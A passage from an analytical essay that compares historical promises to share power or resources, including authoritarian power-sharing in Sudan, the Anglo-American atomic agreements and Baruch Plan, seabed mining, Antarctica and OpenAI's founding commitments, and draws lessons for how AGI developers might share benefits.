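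The findings on constraints depend heavily on written rules. The study recommends civilian control of the armed forces, but the only item about soldiers in its index of constraints is a ban on military members serving in the legislature. A country could have that ban and an army that ignored the government. To reduce the risk that breakdowns were causing changes in the rules, the study measured institutions five years before the outcome. It also used colonial history and other background factors as instruments, though these could affect democracy in other ways.

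### When an autocrat's concessions bind

A winner with a decisive strategic advantage might look more like an autocrat than an elected government, so research on dictatorships is also relevant. In *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020), Meng reports that between 1946 and 2008, autocracies had a ruling party 87% of the time and a legislature 85% of the time. Yet 44% of their leadership changes were not peaceful. Institutions this common cannot explain why some regimes outlast their leaders and others collapse. In an earlier article, *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes* (2019), Meng found that most ruling parties did not survive the death or departure of their founding leader.

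Meng argues that a concession binds a ruler only if it gives someone else enough power to become a threat. A vice president or defence minister who stays in post can build a following, and other members of the elite can rally around that person if the ruler breaks a promise. Tanzania and Guinea both had a single ruling party, a legislature and regular elections after independence. Tanzania's presidents kept their vice presidents in post and came to accept term limits and a fixed order of succession. In Guinea, Ahmed Sékou Touré had no defence minister for much of his rule and frequently replaced those he did appoint. Tanzania's ruling party is still in power, but in Guinea the army seized power soon after Touré died in 1984.

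Across 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010, Meng found that leaders who began in a weak position and accepted such limits faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer than weak leaders who did not. This supports the insurance argument for signing.

*Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) applies a similar test to agreements. If a ruler gives rivals money or offices but no means of enforcing the deal, the paper calls it a transfer of spoils rather than power-sharing. It argues that a ruler will share power only if the challenger can punish a refusal, the challenger is willing to refrain from attacking if the ruler agrees, and the ruler finds the loss of power acceptable. In the summer of 2019, when the generals needed an agreement, Sudan's civilians could threaten unrest, but they got no lasting means of punishing a breach.

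Experience of working together can make up for some of this. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* (2022), Meng and Paine argue that rebel leaders who win power can make credible deals with their commanders because they had to share authority with them during a long war. Sudan's generals and civilians had no such history, and they signed their pact about ten weeks after the killings in Khartoum.

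Unlike the civilians, Hemedti had his own army, so al-Burhan could not simply dismiss him. Hemedti remained deputy leader after the coup. But Meng, Paine and Powell warn that a partner with the arms to defend a deal can also use them to overthrow the ruler. In December 2022 the generals signed a new plan for civilian rule, which required the RSF to merge into the regular army. The two commanders could not agree on how quickly to merge or who would command the combined force. Each had reason to fear what the other would do after the merger, much as Walter's theory predicts. They went to war in April 2023, and the fighting has continued into 2026.

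## Atomic energy: the Anglo-American promise to share and the Baruch Plan

Unlike the rivals in Colombia and Sudan, who were dividing control of existing governments, the United States and Britain promised in August 1943 to share control of a weapon that neither had yet built. They feared Germany might build it first. After the United States built the bomb, it offered to hand over its atomic monopoly to an international authority in stages, but the Soviet Union would not agree to the terms. By January 1948 Britain had given up its right to veto the bomb's use.

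### What Roosevelt and Churchill promised

Britain was the first country to start a concerted bomb programme, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). By 1942 it lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant for separating uranium, Brown writes in *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years*. The United States had the resources, and it became reluctant to let British scientists join its project. President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill ended the standoff at Quebec on 19 August 1943. Their agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), has five clauses:

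1. The two countries would never use the weapon against each other.
2. Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
3. Neither would give third parties information about it without the other's consent.
4. The American president would set the terms on which Britain shared in any industrial or commercial benefits after the war, because the United States was bearing far more of the cost.
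5. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant.

The fourth clause promised Britain very little. Churchill gave up any commercial interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just", so the United States, the likely winner, would decide how much to share.

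The fifth clause also set rules for exchanging information. Scientists working on the same problems would share everything, but exchanges about designing and running large plants would depend on special arrangements, to be made where they would speed up the project. Britain would need this knowledge of large plants to build its own bomb.

Roosevelt and Churchill went further at Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944. They agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". They also rejected a proposal to tell the world about the project and seek international control. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged both men to open talks with the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. They responded by calling for enquiries into his activities, according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill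 "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). Much like the parties to Colombia's National Front, the two leaders agreed to share with each other and exclude everyone else, including the Soviet Union, which was then their ally.

### After the bomb worked

Britain used its consent right once, when it agreed to the bombing of Japan in 1945. The promises then began to fail, partly because so few people knew about them. *The Nuclear Certificate* reports that Churchill had declined even to consult the ministers in charge of the armed services. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, responsible American officials had no authenticated text of the Hyde Park memorandum. Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy, according to a note to Churchill's letter in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill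 Society (2013).

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 without knowing what Roosevelt had promised Britain. The Act created a civilian commission to run the American programme and tightly restricted information about making weapons and nuclear material, with no exception for Britain.

Secrecy was only part of the explanation, because Truman's administration was backing away from the promises before the Act passed. In November 1945 Truman signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain then announced that it would build reactors to produce plutonium and asked for help. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department adviser Arneson, describes the dispute that followed. The Americans worried about helping to build reactors in a country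 so exposed to attack in a future war. They also pointed out that the new United Nations Charter required members to register their agreements, so a new deal with Britain might become public and disrupt talks on international control. Truman told Prime Minister Clement Attlee that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant help with building reactors.

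Britain still had uranium ore that the United States needed. Under an arrangement of July 1946, each country received half of all newly available ore. British stocks grew far beyond what Britain could use, while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 the Americans decided to reopen negotiations.

In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Forrestal, the secretary of defense, recorded a planning meeting that month at which two senior Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, discussed the British consent right with Robert Lovett of the State Department. Lovett's first objective was to end the consent right, and he also wanted Britain to ship most of its 3,250 tons of uranium across the Atlantic. Vandenberg said that if Britain did not meet these objectives, he would propose conditions on long-term American aid to Britain, which badly needed the money.

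In January 1948 the three governments agreed on new terms, known as the modus vivendi. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, along with Britain's veto, and the United States then received most of the available ore. The new terms provided for exchanges of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed, but the Americans shared less than Britain wanted. The United States had returned to negotiations because of Britain's uranium, but Britain's need for aid weakened its bargaining position.

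Attlee tried to recover some influence in December 1950, when newspapers were reporting that Truman might use the bomb in the Korean War. Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record* (1950) reports that Truman told Attlee he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman refused, saying that writing down a man's word did not make it any better. The next day his advisers, remembering how angry Congress had been about the consent right, drafted a weaker public statement. The Americans then asked the British to delete Truman's promise from their minutes. The British deleted it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own.

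In January 1952 the two governments announced that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision. This commitment was narrower than the Quebec veto, but Britain had some practical means of insisting on its rights because the bases were on British soil.

### Why sharing resumed in 1958

Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952 and its first hydrogen bombs in 1957. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear weapons as far as the United States. The following summer, Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to let the government share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, a condition that only Britain could meet. The United States and Britain signed a Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, which is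 still in force. A 1959 amendment extended it to nuclear materials and weapon parts.

The United States refused to help while Britain lacked a bomb and became generous once Britain had shown that it could build one alone. This made sense for the Americans, because sharing with an existing nuclear power would not create another, and Britain could offer weapons research in return. The United States also had a reasonable security concern earlier, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British wartime team, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The effect of Britain's bombs is hard to separate from that of Sputnik, but the bombs made Britain eligible for help, and Sputnik probably explains much of the urgency. There is little sign that Roosevelt's promise at Hyde Park still mattered.

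### Insurance or payment?

British officials tended to think of the wartime deal as a trade. Brown reports that Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the project, worried that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset", which suggests that he wanted to trade it while it still had value. Attlee later argued that Britain had given up its own wartime plants voluntarily and was entitled to help in return. An MP similarly complained in the House of Commons in 1951 that Britain had "handed over to America a great national asset" (Hansard, 1951).

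On this view, the problem was the order of the exchange. Britain handed over its knowledge during the war, but most of what it expected in return was due afterwards, when the United States no longer needed British help and Britain could not take the knowledge back.

The agreement fits the insurance argument less well. In Forethought's model, neither country knows which of them will win. By 1943 both governments knew that the large plants would be in the United States, because they had written in the agreement that building them on both sides of the Atlantic would be wasteful. The Americans faced little risk of ending up without the bomb while Britain had it, so they had little reason to insure against that outcome. Both countries did face the risk that Germany would get the bomb first. Pooling their work reduced that risk, but it did not require a promise to share afterwards.

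The consent right was the clearest insurance in the deal. Lovett told the senators that it came partly from Britain's fear of reprisals if the United States used the bomb in Europe. It protected Britain against its partner's decisions, and Britain gave its research in return. The deal was therefore mostly an exchange, with some insurance for Britain. An AI developer that gave a stronger competitor its research for a share of the eventual winnings would be similarly exposed to that competitor's decisions.

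### An offer from the side that was ahead

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when it offered to put them under international control. In January 1946 the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson. The committee appointed five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was one of the five. Their study, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, appeared in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

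The consultants first considered a ban on atomic weapons backed by inspections, and unanimously rejected it. Peaceful and military programmes use much of the same material and equipment, so a country could legally develop atomic power and then divert the material and equipment to bombs. By one estimate, a single plant of one type would need 300 inspectors. They would have to know as much as the people they were watching, yet the work would be too dreary to attract good scientists. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

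The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would control the world's uranium, run the plants that could produce bomb material and conduct its own research. Governments and companies could still do safer work, some of it under licence. Inspection would become much simpler, since anyone else found operating a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever their explanation.

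The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries where they stood. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants within reach. Forethought's remedy, equal growth for AI rivals, relies on a similar balance. The plan also combined a restraint agreement with a sharing agreement, because countries would give up national weapons and share control of the technology.

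Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining. In his speech of 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946) by Atomic Archive, he also called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and demanded that no country be able to veto it. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers on the Security Council could block sanctions, including sanctions against itself.

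The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal five days later. He wanted a treaty banning atomic weapons first and measures to check compliance only afterwards, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *international control*.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority | National governments |
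| When the US gives up its bombs | At a late stage, with the date left open | After controls and penalties are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| How violators are punished | Not specified; other countries have time to respond | Severe penalties that no country can veto | National laws, and Security Council action subject to veto |

The public argument was mostly about the veto, which may have mattered little. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by going to war. A Soviet veto could not have prevented that, and a rule against vetoes would not have forced anyone to fight the Soviet Union. The United Nations had no army that could enforce the treaty against either superpower.

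### Who would go first

The order of steps was a more serious obstacle. Under Baruch's plan, one of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. The United States would release some scientific information early but keep its bombs until the system was working. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium resources and the state of its research, and the Americans asked to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

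Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what it wanted and then stop. The problem was already present in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which also made control of raw materials the Authority's first job and reassured American readers that the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the plan collapsed at any point during the transition.

Soviet leaders had good reason to fear such a survey. It could have helped American planners, who in the late 1940s struggled to choose targets for an attack on the Soviet Union because they knew little about it. Several American generals favoured a preventive war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

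Gromyko's plan shifted the danger to the United States, which had demobilised much of its army and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. If the United States destroyed its stockpile within three months while the Soviet Union was secretly building bombs, it could lose its deterrent and its lead.

Suppose working international control is worth 60 points to each side and an arms race is worth 40. If one side goes first and the other then backs out, the first side gets 10 points and the other gets 50. Going first is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side will follow is above 60%. The side going second needs no trust, since it gets more than 40 points either way. Each government in effect proposed a plan that required most of the trust to come from the other.

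Small alternating steps can reduce this risk. If the first step is small enough that a betrayal would leave the side taking it with 35 points, that side needs only a 20% chance that the other will follow. But the Soviet Union could not easily reveal its secrets this way, because even partial information about its mines and factories could help an attacker, and it could never take the information back.

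### The vote and what lay behind it

The Soviet position softened. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. Molotov also accepted that no country should have a veto over routine inspections.

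Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the only major point still in dispute was whether violators could be punished without a veto. That was probably too hopeful, since Gromyko was still asking for a prompt ban on atomic weapons, while the report would allow a ban only as part of a wider control treaty. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan never took effect.

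Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. Zaidi and Dafoe think the American administration had lost hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. Each government wanted the other to be blamed for the failure. Their public offers to share are therefore weak evidence of what either would have done if the other had accepted.

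### A monopoly of four years

The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants supported international control partly because they expected the American monopoly to end. They thought the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. This was the insurance argument applied to a country already in the lead, which would give up a temporary advantage in return for protection once others had caught up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, saw less need for such protection. He compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and he doubted that the Soviet Union could get enough good uranium. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

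The monopoly never gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and its military planners did not think they could defeat the Soviet Union without unacceptable losses. It still abandoned its promise to Britain, so a winner can evidently stop sharing without overwhelming power. The consultants' reason for offering to share would not apply to a country that expected its lead to be permanent.

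Britain and the United States were also allies. Britain lost its veto but did not have to fear an American attack, and from 1949 the North Atlantic Treaty committed the United States to defend it. This made the broken promise easier for Britain to bear and may be one reason it did not fight harder to keep its rights. Rivals would have much more to lose if such a promise between them were broken.

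The Soviet Union, which had no promise of a share, eventually protected itself by catching up. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, so a state that came second could still become reasonably secure. They see no obvious point at which the strategic value of AI would similarly level off. If there is none, a country that fell behind might never become secure by building its own systems, and would depend much more on whatever the winner had agreed to share.

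## Seabed minerals: sharing agreed before mining was possible

In 1970 the members of the United Nations promised to share the minerals of the deep ocean floor, which nobody could yet collect, whereas Britain and the United States had made their atomic promises about a project already under way. No company has mined the minerals commercially since, but governments have written the terms for sharing them twice. The United States is now preparing to license mining outside those terms.

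### A principle without a price

The main target of seabed mining is the polymetallic nodule, a lump of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Vast numbers of them lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific between Mexico and Hawaii. By the 1960s some engineers thought that collecting them would soon be profitable. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that the few countries with the technology would divide the seabed among themselves, and he asked the General Assembly to act before that happened.

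The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) called the seabed beyond national limits "the common heritage of mankind". It said that no country could own any part of it or acquire rights that conflicted with an international regime "to be established". A later treaty was to ensure that states shared the benefits equitably, with special attention to developing countries. The Assembly passed the declaration by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions.

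The United States voted in favour. This committed it to little, because the declaration was not a binding treaty and left open who would mine, how much they would pay and who would decide. A year earlier the Assembly had told states, in a much more specific resolution, not to exploit the seabed until a regime existed. That resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, and the United States voted against it.

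### The machinery of 1982

Negotiators took until 1982 to agree on the terms, which form Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Part XI created the International Seabed Authority, to which every party to the Convention belongs. The Authority would license states and companies to mine, and would also mine for itself through a body called the Enterprise.

The Convention gave the Enterprise somewhere to mine by adapting the method in which one child cuts a cake and the other chooses. A company applying for a site must propose an area big enough for two mines, divide it into halves of equal estimated value and hand over its data on both. The Authority then picks one half and reserves it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. If the company made one part worth 70 and the other 30, it would probably be left with the 30, so it does best to divide the area evenly. The Authority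 also receives its half when the company applies, so it does not have to rely on the company to keep a promise to share after making money.

The Enterprise needed technology and money to mine the reserved sites. Companies therefore had to sell it their technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy what it needed elsewhere, and member states had to finance its first mine through interest-free loans and loan guarantees. Companies would also pay the Authority. Under one of two payment options, they would owe 5% of the value of their metals for the first ten years of production and 12% after that.

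### Who expected to win

The seabed negotiators were uncertain about different things from the two countries in Forethought's model. They did not know what nodules would be worth or when mining would begin, but they could see who was likely to mine. By the mid-1970s companies from the United States, Canada, Japan and western Europe had formed consortia, and in 1978 one consortium raised hundreds of tonnes of nodules in a trial.

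Uncertainty about the size of a prize does not by itself create a demand for insurance. In the earlier court example, a party with only a 5% chance of losing would avoid an expected loss of 2 points by accepting the court but give up an expected 9.5 points, so it should refuse. If there were also a 90% chance that the contest would be worth nothing to anyone, both figures would fall to a tenth, and the party should still refuse. The United States also had little to fear from losing, since a country that got no nodules could keep buying nickel from mines on land.

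American governments negotiated anyway because they wanted other things from the same treaty, especially the right to send warships and submarines through narrow straits. In 1970 President Nixon proposed a treaty that would treat the deep seabed as common heritage and pay royalties to developing countries. In 1976 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger offered to help finance the Enterprise. These offers look more like one side of a trade, as Britain's atomic research had been, than like insurance.

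Ronald Reagan's administration rejected the mining terms because they required the sale of technology, limited production and would eventually let three-quarters of the members change the mining rules for everyone. In April 1982 the United States and three other countries voted against the Convention, while 130 voted for it. The following year Reagan announced that his government would treat the Convention's navigation rules as existing customary law. Other countries disputed that a state could take only the parts it liked, but the United States kept sailing through the straits without accepting the mining terms.

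Congress had already set less generous sharing terms of its own. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 let the government license American companies to mine in international waters until a treaty was ready. An accompanying tax of about 0.75% of the metals' value would have gone into a fund for international sharing. No one had mined anything by the time the tax expired ten years later.

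### What the 1994 Agreement removed

The Convention was due to enter into force in November 1994 with hardly any industrial countries as members. The Authority would have had few members able to pay for it and few able to mine. That July, governments adopted an Implementation Agreement that rewrote Part XI to meet the industrial countries' objections:

| | Convention of 1982 | After the Agreement of 1994 |
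|---|---|---|
| Technology | Companies must sell it to the Enterprise if it cannot buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise buys on the open market or forms joint ventures |
| The Enterprise's first mine | Member states finance it | Member states owe nothing, and the Enterprise starts with joint ventures |
| Payments by miners | Rates written into the treaty | The Authority sets rates later, in line with those for mining on land |
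| Output | A ceiling protects mines on land | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Changing the rules | Three-quarters of members can eventually bind the rest | This power no longer applies |
| Votes in the 36-member Council | No group has its own veto | Three of the four major consumers, or three of the four major investors, can block a decision |

The Agreement removed or postponed almost every duty that would have cost a successful miner a known amount. It kept the principle of common heritage and the duty to share benefits, neither of which specified an amount. It also kept the system of reserved sites, which applies before a company has earned anything.

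Developing countries gave up claims on mining profits partly because of the industrial countries' bargaining power, but also because those profits looked decades away. Metal prices had fallen, and most of the Western consortia had lost interest. The collapse of communism had also made a publicly owned mining enterprise much less fashionable than in the 1970s.

Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined on the new terms. President Clinton signed the Agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it. Developing countries had made most of their concessions to attract the United States but had not made them conditional on its joining. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records that members elected Italy to a Council seat on the understanding that Italy would give it up if the United States became a member.

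### Licences from Washington

The forecasts of 1982 were partly wrong about who would lead. China now holds more exploration contracts from the Authority than any other country. The United States could have responded by joining after all, as insurance, but President Trump revived the 1980 Act instead. His executive order of 24 April 2025, *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources*, told officials to speed up licences and permits for mining "in areas beyond national jurisdiction" and to counter China's growing influence over seabed minerals. An accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unleashes America’s Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025), describes the aim as American dominance.

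The order also called for a report on whether an international system for sharing the benefits was feasible. If the United States created one, it would set the terms for everyone else, much as it could with Britain under the Quebec Agreement.

The most advanced applicant is a subsidiary of The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm. In December 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences, gave notice that the subsidiary had applied to explore (NOAA 2025). A rule of 21 January 2026 combined the reviews for exploration and commercial mining (NOAA, *Deep Seabed Mining*). In March NOAA received a new application from the same company for both. On 28 April NOAA found that the application contained the required information, but WorkBoat notes that this is not an approval.

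By the end of September NOAA had also certified the exploration part, a further step towards a licence. Two conservation groups sued, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). TMC expected a final decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The November exploration leases (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026) are separate, because they cover American federal waters, where the promise to share never applied.

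Other companies have followed TMC. According to an analysis by the news service Mongabay, presented in The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, companies have sought or already hold American rights to an area of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone about half as large as the area the Authority has designated for mining over the past 25 years. Most applications date from the past year and a half. Some overlap with one another, and some with sites under contract to the Authority or reserved for developing countries.

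### How the Authority responded

TMC first gained access to the nodules through the sharing system. Two of its other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, hold exploration contracts from the Authority for sites reserved for developing countries. Greenpeace told the Council in July 2026 that the American application used data the two subsidiaries had collected under those contracts. If so, the exclusive rights the Authority granted helped the company prepare to mine without going through the Authority.

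In July 2025 the Authority opened an inquiry into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. In January 2026 it wrote to 21 of them, and all replied that they had nothing to report. TMC's two subsidiaries then took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. This was the first contentious case before the tribunal's seabed chamber (*Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). On 18 July 2026 the chamber let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to explain its procedure to the companies.

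Days later the Council gave the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary another five years of exclusive exploration. The subsidiary had met the formal criteria for renewal, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), and several governments insisted that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. But it meant that a company could keep exploration rights under the system while preparing to leave it.

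Members unanimously reaffirmed that only the Authority may regulate mining on the international seabed, and many called unilateral mining illegal. The American delegation replied that its government had received applications but not yet approved any. China, Russia and the African states were among those that objected to the overlap of about 80,000 square kilometres with the reserved sites.

The members could not agree on a response. The secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, proposed asking the tribunal whether members must refuse to recognise rights to minerals taken outside the system. A clear duty to refuse could make the metals harder to sell abroad. Russia supported a request to the tribunal and China did so in principle, but many others wanted to redraft the questions first. The members put off the decision until 2027.

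A company that wanted to mine through the Authority would have to wait as well. The Authority has been writing its rules for commercial mining since 2014 and will not finish them this year. Its members have not yet chosen between paying each country its share directly and creating a fund to which countries would apply. The campaign group Oceans North, citing a consultants' study, has warned that South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax from mines on land, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. By this account, the Authority could not compensate such countries and still have money left to share. The Enterprise, which was supposed to mine on behalf of humanity, has a budget of $794,500 for the next two years.

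### Antarctica, where nobody knew who would gain

Seven of the 12 countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them later. None of the 12 knew whether the ice covered anything valuable or who would be best placed to extract it.

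The Antarctic Treaty froze territorial claims instead of dividing the continent. No country had to give up its claim, and nothing anyone did while the treaty was in force could strengthen or weaken one. The treaty banned new claims and military bases, and let each of the 12 signatories inspect any other's stations at any time. After 30 years, there would be a review only if a country with a vote under the treaty called for it.

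These duties were the same for everyone, whereas Part XI mostly required countries that could mine to pay countries that could not. A government that does not know which side it will be on has reason to accept equal duties. Once it expects to pay, it will want something in return, and in the seabed negotiations such countries had to be offered navigation rights and later vetoes. Forethought's calculation that the room for a deal shrinks as a winner emerges supports this. If AI developers promised to share future profits when one of them was already far ahead, they would be closer to the seabed negotiators than to the signatories of 1959, however uncertain they all were about what AGI would be worth.

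Antarctica was also an easier case, because the treaty mainly limits what countries may do there, and nobody has yet had a profitable mine to give up. The parties did negotiate rules for mining in the 1980s, but Australia and France refused to ratify them. In 1991, when the treaty's first 30 years ended, no country called for a review, and the parties agreed to ban mining. No country had a large enough lead to gain much from reopening the terms. From 2048, any country with a vote under the treaty can request a conference to review the ban.

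## OpenAI's founding promises and what became of them

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Unlike the governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty, which made promises to one another, it made most of its promises to humanity as a whole, which could neither bargain over the terms nor sue over a breach. Its founders said that no person or company should keep the benefits of AGI for itself. Over the next four years, OpenAI backed this with nonprofit control, a commitment to help a rival that was close to AGI, a cap on investors' returns, and contract terms that would deny AGI to Microsoft, a major investor. The cap and the Microsoft terms no longer apply. The nonprofit still has legal control, but the commitment to help a rival remains only in OpenAI's 2018 charter.

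### A race with Google

A court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of OpenAI's founders, made many of their early messages public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these and others that OpenAI released. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, run by Demis Hassabis. In February 2016, Musk told colleagues that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

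The founders responded by entering the race. Like the Ukrainian politicians in Popova's research, they feared losing and put their effort into winning. Nothing in the published messages suggests that they considered insuring themselves against losing by offering Google a deal in which the winner would share with the loser.

Altman's first plan also let very few people decide how the technology would be shared. A foundation would own it and use it "for the good of the world". If it was unclear what that meant, Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would decide. The "open" in OpenAI did not mean that the laboratory would always publish its methods. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote in January 2016 that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed.

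### The 2017 dispute over control

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they needed far more money than donors would give, and began to design a for-profit company. Musk wanted more than half the shares. In August Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between the founders, told him that Sutskever and Greg Brockman insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, with a guarantee that power over the company would be spread more widely after the first two or three years.

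Musk answered in September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. As the board grew to 16, his four seats would come to carry only a quarter of the votes. However, each new director would need approval from all but one of the existing directors. Any two members of the seven-person board could therefore block an addition, so Musk's four appointees could have kept his majority indefinitely, and the others had to trust him to give up control.

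Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman on 20 September that they had been careless about control of the company. They feared Musk would keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary". They disagreed with his claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because once the company was on track to AGI it would matter much more than any individual. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could create one instead. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk ended the talks nine minutes later. OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, and Musk left its board in February 2018.

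This was partly insurance. In the earlier court example, a party should accept limits if it has more than a 1 in 5 chance of losing. A founder who thought all four were equally likely to end up in control would have a 3 in 4 chance of losing, so accepting limits would mean giving up an expected 2.5 points to avoid an expected loss of 30. Musk, who would supply most of the money and start with a majority, had much less reason to accept them. The theory therefore correctly predicts who asked for limits and who resisted them.

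Self-protection doesn't explain everything, though. Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up their shares and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, if that would keep Musk as a partner. They said they worried about what one person's control would mean for the world. They also admitted that they had kept quiet about this worry because they expected to make money within two or three years. This suggests that people who expect to share in a victory may do a poor job of protecting everyone else.

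### Who could enforce the promises

OpenAI's later promises covered investors and rivals as well as the founders:

| Promise | Who could enforce it | Did anyone try? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit controls the company | The nonprofit's directors, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware | The directors in 2023, the attorneys general in 2025 | In force, but nearly the same people sit on both boards |
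| OpenAI helps a rival that is close to AGI | The nonprofit's directors | Not publicly | In the 2018 charter, missing from the 2026 principles |
| Investors' returns have a cap | The nonprofit's directors and the attorneys general | Critics asked the attorneys general to protect it | Gone |
| Microsoft gets no rights to AGI | OpenAI, by declaring that it had built AGI | No | Gone |

When OpenAI made these promises, it looked unlikely to win. Musk wrote in December 2018 that without dramatic change its chance of being relevant next to Google was "0%. Not 1%." An organization sacrifices little by promising to share a victory it is unlikely to achieve, so the early promises are weak evidence of what OpenAI would accept once it had an advantage to give up.

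### Helping a rival that is ahead

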